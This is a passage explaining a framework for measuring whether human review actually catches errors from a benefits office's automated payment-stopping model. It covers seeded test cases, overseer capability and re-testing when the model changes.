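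If the benefits office's reviewers catch 75% of the errors, 50 of the 200 wrong stops a month remain; if they catch 30%, the rate estimated from real cases, 140 remain. An office that wrote only "human review in place" beside the risk would not know which figure applied. The framework's developers, several of whom work for AstraZeneca, NVIDIA and the clinical-research company IQVIA, based it on interviews with 18 specialists and a survey of 113 sources. They say further work should assess whether different assessors get the same results with it.

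Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They argue that whether people catch errors and so reduce harm depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work. Seeded cases test the first two together. They can't test how well the interventions work, because the office deliberately keeps reviewers' answers to these cases out of the payment system. To test that, the office has to repeat its pre-launch test on invented claimants.

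The office could require both tests for every change to the process. Before a new version of the model goes live, reviewers would work through a fresh set of seeded cases on the new screen. The set should include mistakes the new version makes, since reviewers who have learned to spot one model's misread payslips may be unprepared for other kinds of error.
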